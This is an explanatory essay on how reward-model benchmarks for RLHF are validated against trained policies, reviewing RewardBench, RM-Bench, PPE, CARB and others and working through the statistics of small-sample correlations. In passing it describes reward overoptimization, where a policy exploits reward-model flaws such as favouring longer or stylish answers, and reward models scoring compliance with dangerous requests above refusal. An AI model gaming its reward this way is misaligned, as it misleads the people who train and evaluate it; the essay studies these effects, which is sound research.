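# How much validation a reward-model benchmark needs before it can claim to predict policy performance

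## Reward models, policies and benchmarks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People compare answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare reward models without training a language model.

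*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two 2011 papers on learning from pairwise preferences, and its present name caught on about ten years later. It is now one of several methods used to train a language model after its initial training on raw text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, places it alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Reward models matter most for tasks where no such program exists.

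### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and most later work follows the same recipe. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate. This produced the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the system that acts, which here is the language model that writes the answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking can be split into pairs of answers, from six pairs for four answers to 36 for nine.

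The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer exchanged for one that outputs a single number, the score r. To learn from pairs it needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for paired comparisons, which gives the probability that a person chooses answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

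The formula gives an answer a 50% chance of being chosen when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual choice. It is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

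Only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves the stronger result that if two reward models differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, the same policy is best under both.

Reward models never fit human preferences perfectly, partly because people disagree with each other. The contractors who supplied the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on, and 70% accurate for other contractors.

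In the last stage the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts x and answers y, is

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the initial policy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice, training lowers each answer's score by β times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become. With β at 0.05, the value in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), an answer that training has made 20 times more likely loses 0.15 points. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without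 the penalty the policy may collapse into a few high-scoring phrasings. If the policy moves too far, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

They also derive the policy that maximises the objective exactly. It takes the initial policy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. At β = 0.05, if the reward model scores the worse of two answers 0.1 points above the better one, the odds of the worse answer are multiplied by about seven. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but the formula shows why the size of a reward model's errors matters as well as their direction.

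### Three ways to use a reward model

To test whether a benchmark predicts policy performance, researchers use each reward model to guide a policy and measure downstream quality, meaning how good the resulting answers are. These studies commonly use three procedures, which differ greatly in how much optimization pressure they put on the reward model's errors.

Best-of-N sampling is the gentlest way to optimize against a reward model. A fixed model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. No weights change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the resulting KL divergence from the initial policy as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 16, and reaching about 10 nats takes 60,000 samples. A bad reward model can do only limited harm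 here, since it chooses among answers that the initial policy was fairly likely to write anyway. Still, each extra sample raises both the chance that the pool contains a correct answer and the chance that it contains one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, plotted the quality of the selected answer as the pool grew to 32, and many reward models overoptimized on a set of programming problems.

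Direct preference optimization (DPO) does change the weights. In its original form it needs no separate reward model: the policy trains straight on preference pairs, and the loss for each pair is

−log σ( β · [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and a log-ratio is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the initial policy. Validation studies bring the reward model back in as the labeler. Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Every reward model in the comparison scored all 128,000 answers. Its top-scoring answer to a prompt became the preferred one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank, the same rank for every reward model, became the rejected one. DPO then ran on those 8,000 pairs.

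The reward model never scores the new answers the policy produces during training, so the policy cannot find the reward model's flaws by trial and error. It can still learn the flaws already in the pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the win rates of policies trained with DPO and related methods using the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. The curve rises with distance from the initial policy and then falls.

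Unlike DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) alternates between collecting fresh samples from the current policy and updating the policy on them (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). A clipping rule keeps each update small. At a typical setting, the objective offers no further gain for making a well-rewarded choice more than 20% likelier than it was at the last round of sampling. But small updates add up. If the reward model overrates long lists, the next batch contains more of them, the reward model scores those too, and the policy drifts towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Newer policy-gradient methods such as group relative policy optimization use the same cycle of sampling, scoring and updating.

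How much harder PPO optimizes against a reward model than best-of-N does depends on the measure used. In simulated experiments, where a large "gold" reward model stood in for human preference, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-N. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Frick and colleagues that sampling 32 answers shifts the distribution about as much as PPO does. But Gao and colleagues also warn against comparing methods by KL at all. When they compared the two at equal reward-model scores, the curves looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-N. So PPO gives a reward model's errors more opportunity to affect the policy, but it does not necessarily do more damage at a given reward-model score.

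### How a benchmark computes its score

In an invented example, three reward models score four answers to the test prompt "How many days did February 1900 have?"

| Answer | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "28. Century years are leap years only when 400 divides them." (correct) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| "29. Four divides 1900, so it was a leap year." | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| "29." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
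| "30." | −1.4 | −1.4 | 2.4 |
| Mark for this item | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of items on which the correct answer gets the highest score. Model X gets no credit here, although its scores differ from Model Y's on only one answer, by 0.2 points. Model Z gets full credit, although it scores the correct answer barely above "30". If the benchmark had instead compared the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, Model X would have been right in two of three comparisons.

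The format also determines the score expected from guessing. Random scores put the right answer first in half of all pairs and in a quarter of all four-answer items, so an accuracy of 60% is mediocre in the first format and respectable in the second. The first reward-model benchmark, RewardBench, uses pairs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, built it largely from answers with a checkable defect, such as a bug in a program, because disagreement between annotators had limited accuracy on older test sets to between 60 and 70%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), moved to one correct answer and three wrong ones. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains and reports the plain average of the six domain scores. Five are accuracies, and the sixth, for questions with several right answers, uses a different scoring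 rule. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. Some of that drop must come from the format, since ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is harder than ranking it above one.

The table's result for gaps in score also holds for mistakes in general. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ranking accuracy counts every wrong ordering as equally harmful, but some wrong orderings do no harm in policy-gradient training and others even help.

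### What the benchmark is a substitute for

Researchers use benchmarks to compare reward models because the direct test is expensive. It requires training a policy with each candidate reward model and seeing which policy is best, which Frick and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive". They limited their own comparison to nine reward models because of cost, and judging the nine policies then took six days of voting by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N but ran PPO with only 17. The direct test takes more compute at the frontier. Lambert estimates that a single experimental run in current research on scaling up reinforcement learning takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Comparing 20 reward models at one run each would therefore take at least 200,000 GPU-hours, more than the 147,000 DeepSeek used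 for the entire reinforcement-learning stage of its R1 model.

Kaufmann and colleagues observe that RLHF learns the reward first and trains the policy afterwards, so developers can evaluate the reward model in isolation. A benchmark does this in one pass over a fixed set of answers. Whether the result predicts policy performance is an empirical question, which researchers usually answer by correlating benchmark scores with downstream quality.

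Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures how well two orderings agree and ignores the distances between values. Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across their 113 reward models. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogues, has a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N rankings. Both correlations are high, but a correlation from a handful of reward models has a wide confidence interval, the range of true values consistent with the data. Both also describe best-of-N, which involves no policy training.

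*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the distance between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy trained with it. To measure that gap directly, researchers must train validation policies, which are policies trained with the reward models under comparison solely to check the benchmark. The benchmark exists to avoid this training, so researchers have an incentive to train few validation policies or to substitute a check that takes less compute. What must a study show before a benchmark score counts as a forecast of a trained policy's quality?

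## What benchmark papers claim and what they tested

How much validation a reward-model benchmark needs depends on what its score is supposed to predict. Researchers make at least six kinds of claims for their benchmarks, sometimes several in one sentence, and evidence for a weaker claim often gives little support to a stronger one.

### Six claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | What would refute it |
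|---|---|
| The benchmark finds a flaw in reward models. | The labels are wrong, or the same reward models do well on new items of the same kind. |
| It predicts best-of-N results. | Reward models with higher scores select no better answers from a fixed model. |
| It ranks trained policies in one setup. | With the algorithm, prompts and initial policy held fixed, the order of the trained policies does not follow the order of the scores. |
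| It picks the best reward model. | A reward model lower on the list trains a clearly better policy than the one at the top. |
| It predicts how training will go. | Runs with high-scoring reward models are no faster or steadier than runs with low-scoring ones. |
| It does all this in any setup. | The order changes when researchers switch to another algorithm or initial policy. |

A benchmark can find a flaw in a reward model without training a policy. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B to score three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, in which the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version of the false explanation scored 4.66, the highest of the three.

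The same weakness appeared across the benchmark, which gives every answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of the nearly 40 reward models tested. It preferred the correct answer 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style, but only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. Human annotators checked the chat answers, and programs checked the mathematics and code, so bad labels are an unlikely explanation. This is a weakness in the reward model whether or not anyone trains a policy with it.

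Best-of-N sampling doesn't train a policy, so a study based on it doesn't test whether the benchmark can rank trained policies. A benchmark can also rank policies well without picking the best reward model. If it orders ten reward models perfectly except that it moves the third-best to the top, its Spearman correlation with the true order is still 0.96, but a developer who trusts it ends up with the third-best policy. The difference in quality between that policy and the best one available, called the selection regret, could be negligible or large, and it can't be determined from the correlation. A benchmark may also find the best reward model but put all the others in the wrong order.

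*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, used reward models of several sizes to train a policy with 7 billion parameters. RewardBench scores agreed with the quality of the reward models overall, but a higher score did not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts on which a judge model compares answers. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, trained the best policy. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, reward scores rose mainly because the policy's answers got longer. The team concluded that such weaknesses affected how well RLHF worked more than benchmark scores did.

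The quality of the finished policies cannot confirm a forecast of how training will go, because two reward models could produce equally good policies, one after a smooth run and the other after several restarts. A claim that a benchmark's predictions hold in any setup is even harder to support, since no finite set of experiments can establish it and one clear reversal of the predicted ranking would refute it. A defensible claim would name the algorithms and initial policies that the researchers tried.

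### Three benchmarks of 2024

For RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues scored more than 80 reward models but trained no policies. Their conclusion calls relating the scores to usefulness in RLHF "a crucial next step" and mentions that first experiments with best-of-N and PPO were under way. They claim that the benchmark exposes particular strengths and weaknesses, and their evidence fits that claim. Developers who choose a reward model by its place on the leaderboard are assuming that the scores predict policy performance, which the paper does not claim.

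Liu and colleagues claim in the abstract of *RM-Bench* that their benchmark "strongly correlates with policy model performance" and is therefore a reliable guide for selecting reward models. Their evidence comes from four reward models and the four policies trained with them. All eight are existing models from Tulu 2.5, a series that the Allen Institute for AI released with *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Each reward model was trained on a different preference dataset, cut to 60,000 examples, and then used to train a policy with PPO. Every PPO run started from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and used the same training data and settings. The comparison is well controlled, because the policies differ only in the reward model used to train them, but it is very small.

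Liu and colleagues used the four policies in two ways. They first tested whether reward models that resist stylish wrong answers train policies that depend less on style. To measure the policies' dependence on style, they compared Arena-Hard-Auto results with and without a correction for length and formatting. Their line chart shows resistance to style rising together in the reward models and the policies, but they report no correlation coefficient. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would not be strong evidence, because two unrelated rankings of four items match exactly one time in 24.

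The second comparison does have a coefficient: accuracy on RM-Bench has a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with the policies' results on mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety tasks. The p-value, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong in either direction if the two quantities are unrelated, is 0.07. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05. For RewardBench, the same calculation gave a correlation of 0.21 and a p-value of 0.51.

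Both published p-values fit 12 data points, the number four policies would give if each were measured in three task areas. They cannot come from four points, because with four a correlation of 0.55 has a p-value of 0.45. But the 12 points are not independent. If one policy is better than the others, it will tend to do better in all three areas and so count three times. The uncertainty is therefore larger than a p-value of 0.07 suggests.

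Liu and colleagues also had to choose which of the benchmark's accuracies to use. For mathematics and safety they used accuracy on pairs where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and for code they used accuracy on pairs with matching styles, sensibly reasoning that answers containing code vary less in style. With so few policies, though, a choice like this can change the coefficient considerably. They do not test whether 0.55 is reliably higher than the 0.21 for RewardBench, which would matter to a reader choosing between the two benchmarks.

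Liu and colleagues describe the correlation inconsistently. Where they report the coefficient, they call it "a moderate positive correlation trending toward significance", but in the abstract and conclusion they call it strong. In an appendix they warn that it may not hold for other base models, training algorithms or settings, which rules out the broadest claim. Their results from four policies trained in one setup are weak evidence that RM-Bench ranks policies better than chance. They also report that reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-N gains on programming and mathematics problems, but they show this in a chart without a coefficient.

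Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, report a positive correlation between their benchmark and "downstream alignment task performance". They measured that performance using best-of-N sampling, which they count as an alignment method. They trained no policies because they considered reinforcement learning too time-consuming and unstable, though a reader could easily take the quoted phrase to mean the performance of trained policies.

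Zhou and colleagues had each reward model choose among five answers to a prompt. The answers came from a single language model in one version of the test and from five different models in the other. They measured the quality of the chosen answers on three test sets: the hard part of MixEval (questions with known answers), Arena-Hard (helpfulness), and AdvBench (safety). They then computed the Spearman correlation between each resulting ranking of the reward models and the ranking on RMB. A figure gives the coefficients without p-values or confidence intervals. RMB's correlations are all positive, and Zhou and colleagues describe RewardBench's as poor.

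Zhou and colleagues do not state how many reward models they tested. They included only discriminative reward models, which output a score, and the RMB leaderboard has eight of those. The other 11 entries are generative reward models, which are ordinary language models prompted to judge the answers. The researchers left these out because having AI models both choose the answers and grade them could compound their biases. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the test omits the top two models on the leaderboard, even though the promise of generative models is one of the paper's main findings.

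RMB contains both pairs and longer lists of answers, and the lists generally correlated better with best-of-N performance. This is useful to anyone who plans to use best-of-N. It is less informative about training, because the lists and the best-of-N test both require the reward model to pick the best of several finished answers. Zhou and colleagues showed that success at this task carries over to new prompts and other language models. Their experiment could not show whether it also carries over to a policy that learns from the reward model.

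### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Several later teams did train policies. One of the better tests is in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Their benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 items covering ten cultures and their languages. Each item has one appropriate answer and three poor ones. They selected 17 reward models that differed in base model, training data and benchmark score, and used each to train a policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Every policy started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They then tested the policies on three sets of multilingual and cultural questions.

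CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the policies' results (a correlation above 0.77, p < 0.001). M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, accounted for less than 10% on the same policies. This is respectable evidence that CARB ranks trained policies in one setup. But M-RewardBench covers general abilities and the outcome was cultural knowledge, so its weak correlation may only mean that a benchmark has to match the task. Zhang and colleagues also ran best-of-16 with 20 reward models and found the same pattern.

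*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces MRMBench, which scores reward models separately on different dimensions of preference. To validate it, the team trained ten reward models from two base models and five amounts of preference data, ranging from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. They then used each reward model to train the same initial policy with PPO, and measured how often the trained policy's answers beat the initial policy's on each dimension. The team concluded that MRMBench can be a reliable indicator of how well a reward model will do in training. Since all ten reward models drew on the same pool of preference data, the test does not show whether this holds for reward models built from different sources.

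The gap between claim and result is larger for *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models can recognise what an individual user wants, rather than what most people would like. The paper used six reward models for both best-of-16 and PPO on a very small policy with half a billion parameters. A larger language model then graded the answers against each user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between benchmark scores and these grades was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The paper nevertheless concludes that the benchmark "strongly correlates" with the quality of the policy's answers in both settings. With only six reward models, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation of 0.37 or higher about one time in four.

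The team anticipated doubts about the small number of reward models and responded with confidence intervals, which extend about three percentage points either side of each reward model's accuracy. They took these as confirmation that the rankings are statistically robust. But they calculated the intervals over the 767 to 1,074 test items in each domain, so the intervals show that the benchmark measures the accuracy of these six reward models precisely, not that the accuracy of another six would correlate with policy performance in the same way. The benchmark beat two older personalised test sets, whose correlations under PPO were 0.03 and 0.14, but six reward models are too few to support a strong conclusion from that difference either.

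How well a benchmark correlates with RLHF results also depends on which benchmark score researchers use. *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for its own measure, which takes the reward model's reasoning into account.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests reward models that judge answers about images, using 5,211 expert-annotated pairs of answers. The abstract reports that the best models reached 72% accuracy and that most struggled with reasoning and safety. It mentions no test on policies and does not claim that benchmark accuracy is linked to policy performance.

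The following table covers nine of the reward-model benchmarks published since 2024. For each one, it gives the most demanding test reported and the number of reward models in that test.

| Benchmark | Source | Most demanding test | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | Lambert and colleagues | None | – |
| Multimodal RewardBench (2025) | Yasunaga and colleagues | None in the abstract | – |
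| RMB (2024) | Zhou and colleagues | Best-of-5 | Not stated; 8 eligible on its leaderboard |
| RM-Bench (2024) | Liu and colleagues | PPO, with ready-made policies | 4 |
| Personalized RewardBench (2026) | *Personalized RewardBench* | PPO | 6 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024) | Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 |
| MRMBench (2025) | *Probing Preference Representations* | PPO | 10 |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 |
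| CARB (2025) | Zhang and colleagues | GRPO | 17 |

Training policies has become a common way to validate a benchmark, but none of these teams trained policies with more than 17 reward models. The newest benchmark in the table has one of the smallest tests, so validation has not improved steadily.

### Benchmarks as diagnostics

Some researchers now expect a good benchmark to correlate with policy performance. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 250 papers, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) list five requirements for a benchmark: broad coverage, control of biases, sensitivity to small changes, scalability and correlation with the policy. For the last, they cite *RM-Bench*, which used four policies. Their table of benchmarks includes metrics, tasks and annotators but not policy correlation, so it doesn't show which benchmarks meet that requirement.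 They also acknowledge that the relationship between accuracy and policy performance "remains poorly understood".

RewardBench fell short of this standard when it appeared. A benchmark that nobody has checked against policies can still be a useful diagnostic, though, as RewardBench's safety items show. They pair refusals with compliant answers, both for dangerous requests and for harmless ones that contain alarming words. UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal for only 18% of the dangerous requests and the helpful answer for 94.8% of the harmless ones. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat had the opposite problem, preferring the refusal for 93% of the dangerous requests but the helpful answer for only 41.6% of the harmless ones. A developer who sees results like UltraRM-13b's has good reason to add safety data or try another reward model before paying for a training run. Lambert and colleagues recommend this kind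 of quick check, and suggest that developers add their own test items to audit a particular property.

Finding a flaw of this kind in a reward model does not establish how the policy will behave after training. A reward model that scores compliance with dangerous requests above refusal can reinforce compliance only if the policy sometimes complies, and a policy that nearly always refuses at the start of training will rarely do so. Passing the test does not guarantee good behaviour either, because the policy may produce answers unlike any in the benchmark.

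RewardBench's separate scores are more useful to a developer looking for flaws than their average is. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and zephyr-7b-gemma-v0.1 have similar overall scores, 68.2 and 66.4. But Qwen scores 62.3 on ordinary chat and 72.0 on safety, while zephyr scores 95.8 and 52.9. Ranking the two models by their averages hides these flaws and assumes that the average predicts which model will train the better policy, an assumption RewardBench was published without testing.

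## How many trained policies a correlation needs

The reliability of a correlation from a validation study depends largely on how many policies the researchers trained. Frick and colleagues published the scores of all nine of their policies, so anyone can check how reliable a correlation across nine policies is.

### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 language models, each pair with a Chatbot Arena user's vote. The other contains 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following, each with 32 answers that a program can mark right or wrong. Frick and colleagues score reward models with seven metrics on the human votes and five on the checkable answers, including ranking accuracy on both. The metrics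 for the human votes also include the Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models and the voters' ranking.

To find out which metrics predict policy quality, the team compared them with the results of its DPO experiment, which trained nine policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Of the 8,000 training prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena. In September 2024, users of the site voted on answers from the nine policies and three unaltered Llama models. An estimated 6,120 people cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models. The team used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into an Arena score for each model. The best of the nine policies scored 44 points above the worst, a lead that corresponds to winning about 56% of the votes between them.

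| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes (%) | Arena score of its policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| *None (initial policy)* | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
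| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The four lowest policies scored between 1172 and 1176, with intervals of about 10 points either way, so their order is noise. A four-point lead means winning 50.6% of the votes, and it would take nearly 30,000 votes between two policies to distinguish that from an even split. None of the four scored above the initial policy. The experiment separates reward models that improved Llama from reward models that did not, but it can't rank the ones that did not.

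Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of a policy's Arena score, and the paper's conclusion reports a Pearson correlation of 0.77 between PPE and downstream performance. Metrics that compare whole rankings of language models had almost no correlation with downstream performance. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest of the nine reward models to the voters' ranking of the 20 language models, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and its policy finished near the bottom.

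Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between these nine reward models' RewardBench scores and the performance of the policies trained with them. But they had picked the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a narrow range of scores can distort a correlation.

The setup favoured PPE. The votes in the benchmark, most of the training prompts and the final judgements all came from users of one website. Four of PPE's authors had also worked on Athene, whose two reward models trained the two best policies.

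### The interval around 0.77

The usual way to put a confidence interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation. Correlations can't exceed 1, so estimates of a strong correlation have little room to err upwards and a lot of room to err downwards. Fisher's formula converts r into a quantity z whose errors are roughly symmetric and whose spread depends only on the number of data points, n. For r = 0.77 and n = 9, the calculation has four steps:

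1. Convert the correlation: z = atanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = 1.02.
2. Find the standard error: 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√6 = 0.41.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way: 1.02 ± 0.80, or 0.22 to 1.82.
4. Convert both ends back with r = tanh(z): 0.22 to 0.95.

On its own, a correlation of 0.77 from nine policies is fair evidence of some relationship (p ≈ 0.015) but poor evidence of a strong one. If benchmark scores and policy quality both follow a normal distribution, a benchmark puts two randomly chosen reward models in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That probability is 57% at the bottom of the confidence interval and 90% at the top, so the benchmark could be anything from little better than guessing to accurate enough for a developer to rely on.

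The next table shows how the interval around an observed correlation of 0.8 shrinks as the number of policies grows. The last column lists studies that trained that many policies, though most of them found correlations other than 0.8.

| Policies | 95% interval for r = 0.8 | Benchmarks validated with this many |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 1.00 | RM-Bench |
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 | Personalized RewardBench |
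| 9 | 0.29 to 0.96 | PPE |
| 17 | 0.52 to 0.92 | RewardBench 2, CARB |
| 27 | 0.60 to 0.90 | – |
| 75 | 0.70 to 0.87 | – |

CARB, the benchmark of cultural knowledge, had almost the same correlation as PPE, but calculated it from 17 policies. Its interval runs from 0.46 to 0.91, so CARB's evidence is considerably stronger.

Researchers can also run the calculation backwards to plan a study. If they expect a correlation of 0.8 and want the lower limit of the interval to be at least 0.6, they need 27 policies. On the z scale these correlations are 1.099 and 0.693, and the gap of 0.405 has to equal 1.96 standard errors, so n − 3 = (1.96/0.405)². Raising the lower limit to 0.7 narrows the gap to 0.231 and takes 75 policies. A team with only nine policies would have to observe a correlation of 0.90 to get a lower limit of 0.6, and a team with 17 would need 0.84.

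Samples of 27 and 75 policies are enough only if the study observes a correlation of at least 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.8, about half of all studies will observe a lower one and miss their target. For an 80% chance of success, the required samples rise to about 51 and 150 policies.

### When the formula fails

Fisher's interval assumes that the data points are independent draws from one population in which both quantities are normally distributed. PPE chose popular and high-performing reward models, not a random sample, so the interval applies at best to reward models of that sort. The nine models are also not fully independent, because six of them form three pairs, each from a single developer. Counting each developer only once would leave six data points, and the interval around 0.77 would run from −0.11 to 0.97. That is the extreme case, because two reward models from one developer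 can train very different policies, as the two from InternLM2 did.

A few outliers can also make the formula misleading. *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* discusses an example with 17 data points, some of them outliers, and a correlation of 0.49. Fisher's formula gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.79, which just excludes zero, while a bootstrap gives an interval from −0.19 to 0.87.

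A bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling the data instead of assuming they are normally distributed. For a study of nine policies, it draws nine at random with replacement, calculates the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Any given policy is missing from about 35% of the draws, so if the correlation depends on one or two policies, it will fall sharply in many draws and the interval will be wide. The bootstrap still has problems with very small samples. An average draw from nine policies contains only about six different ones, and redrawing cannot represent kinds of reward model that the study left out.

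A permutation test checks only whether there is any relationship at all. It shuffles the policies' scores among the reward models and counts how often the shuffled scores give a correlation at least as strong as the real one. Nine policies allow 362,880 orders, which is plenty. Four allow only 24, and a two-sided test on rankings treats the exact reverse order as just as extreme as a perfect match. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2 in 24, or 0.083, so no study with four policies can reach the 5% level with this test.

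Ruling out a correlation of zero is also a low standard for a benchmark used to choose reward models. *A robust Pearson correlation test for a general point null* (Hutson, 2019) describes a bootstrap test that can take any correlation as its null hypothesis. A team could use it to test, for example, whether its benchmark's correlation with policy performance differs from 0.6, without assuming normally distributed data.

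### Choosing the best of many metrics

All these calculations treat 0.77 as if it were the only correlation examined, but Frick and colleagues were openly searching for the metrics that predict best. Their main chart contains 49 correlations for the human votes (seven metrics in seven categories of prompt) and 25 for the checkable answers (five metrics on five tests). All 74 use the same nine policies.

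With nine policies, any correlation stronger than 0.67 in either direction passes the conventional 5% significance test. A metric unrelated to policy quality will pass one time in 20. If researchers try 20 independent useless metrics, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The best of 20 useless metrics typically has a respectable-looking correlation of about 0.63, and the best of 74 has one of about 0.75.

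PPE's result isn't necessarily luck. Its metrics overlap heavily, so 74 correlations offer far fewer than 74 independent chances of a fluke. Ranking accuracy was also the standard measure for reward models before this study, and most researchers would have picked it in advance. The fairest single figure may therefore be the correlation for accuracy on all the human votes together. Calculated from the published scores, it is 0.71, with a Fisher interval from 0.08 to 0.93.

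In the same scores, the correlation varies with the choice of prompts. The policies' Arena scores have a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, 0.75 with accuracy on hard prompts and 0.79 with accuracy on coding prompts. A team that wanted to report a high correlation could choose coding prompts and find a plausible reason afterwards. But each value lies well inside the others' intervals, so nine policies give no good reason to prefer one category.

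The paper's advice about weak spots has the same problem. When Frick and colleagues scored reward models on their weaker categories instead of averaging accuracy over all six, the correlation rose from 0.77 to a peak of 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which its reward model is weak. That is plausible, particularly for training that keeps sampling new answers, and using weaker categories helped with nearly every metric. But the increase is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and the metrics that agree were all tested against the same nine policies.

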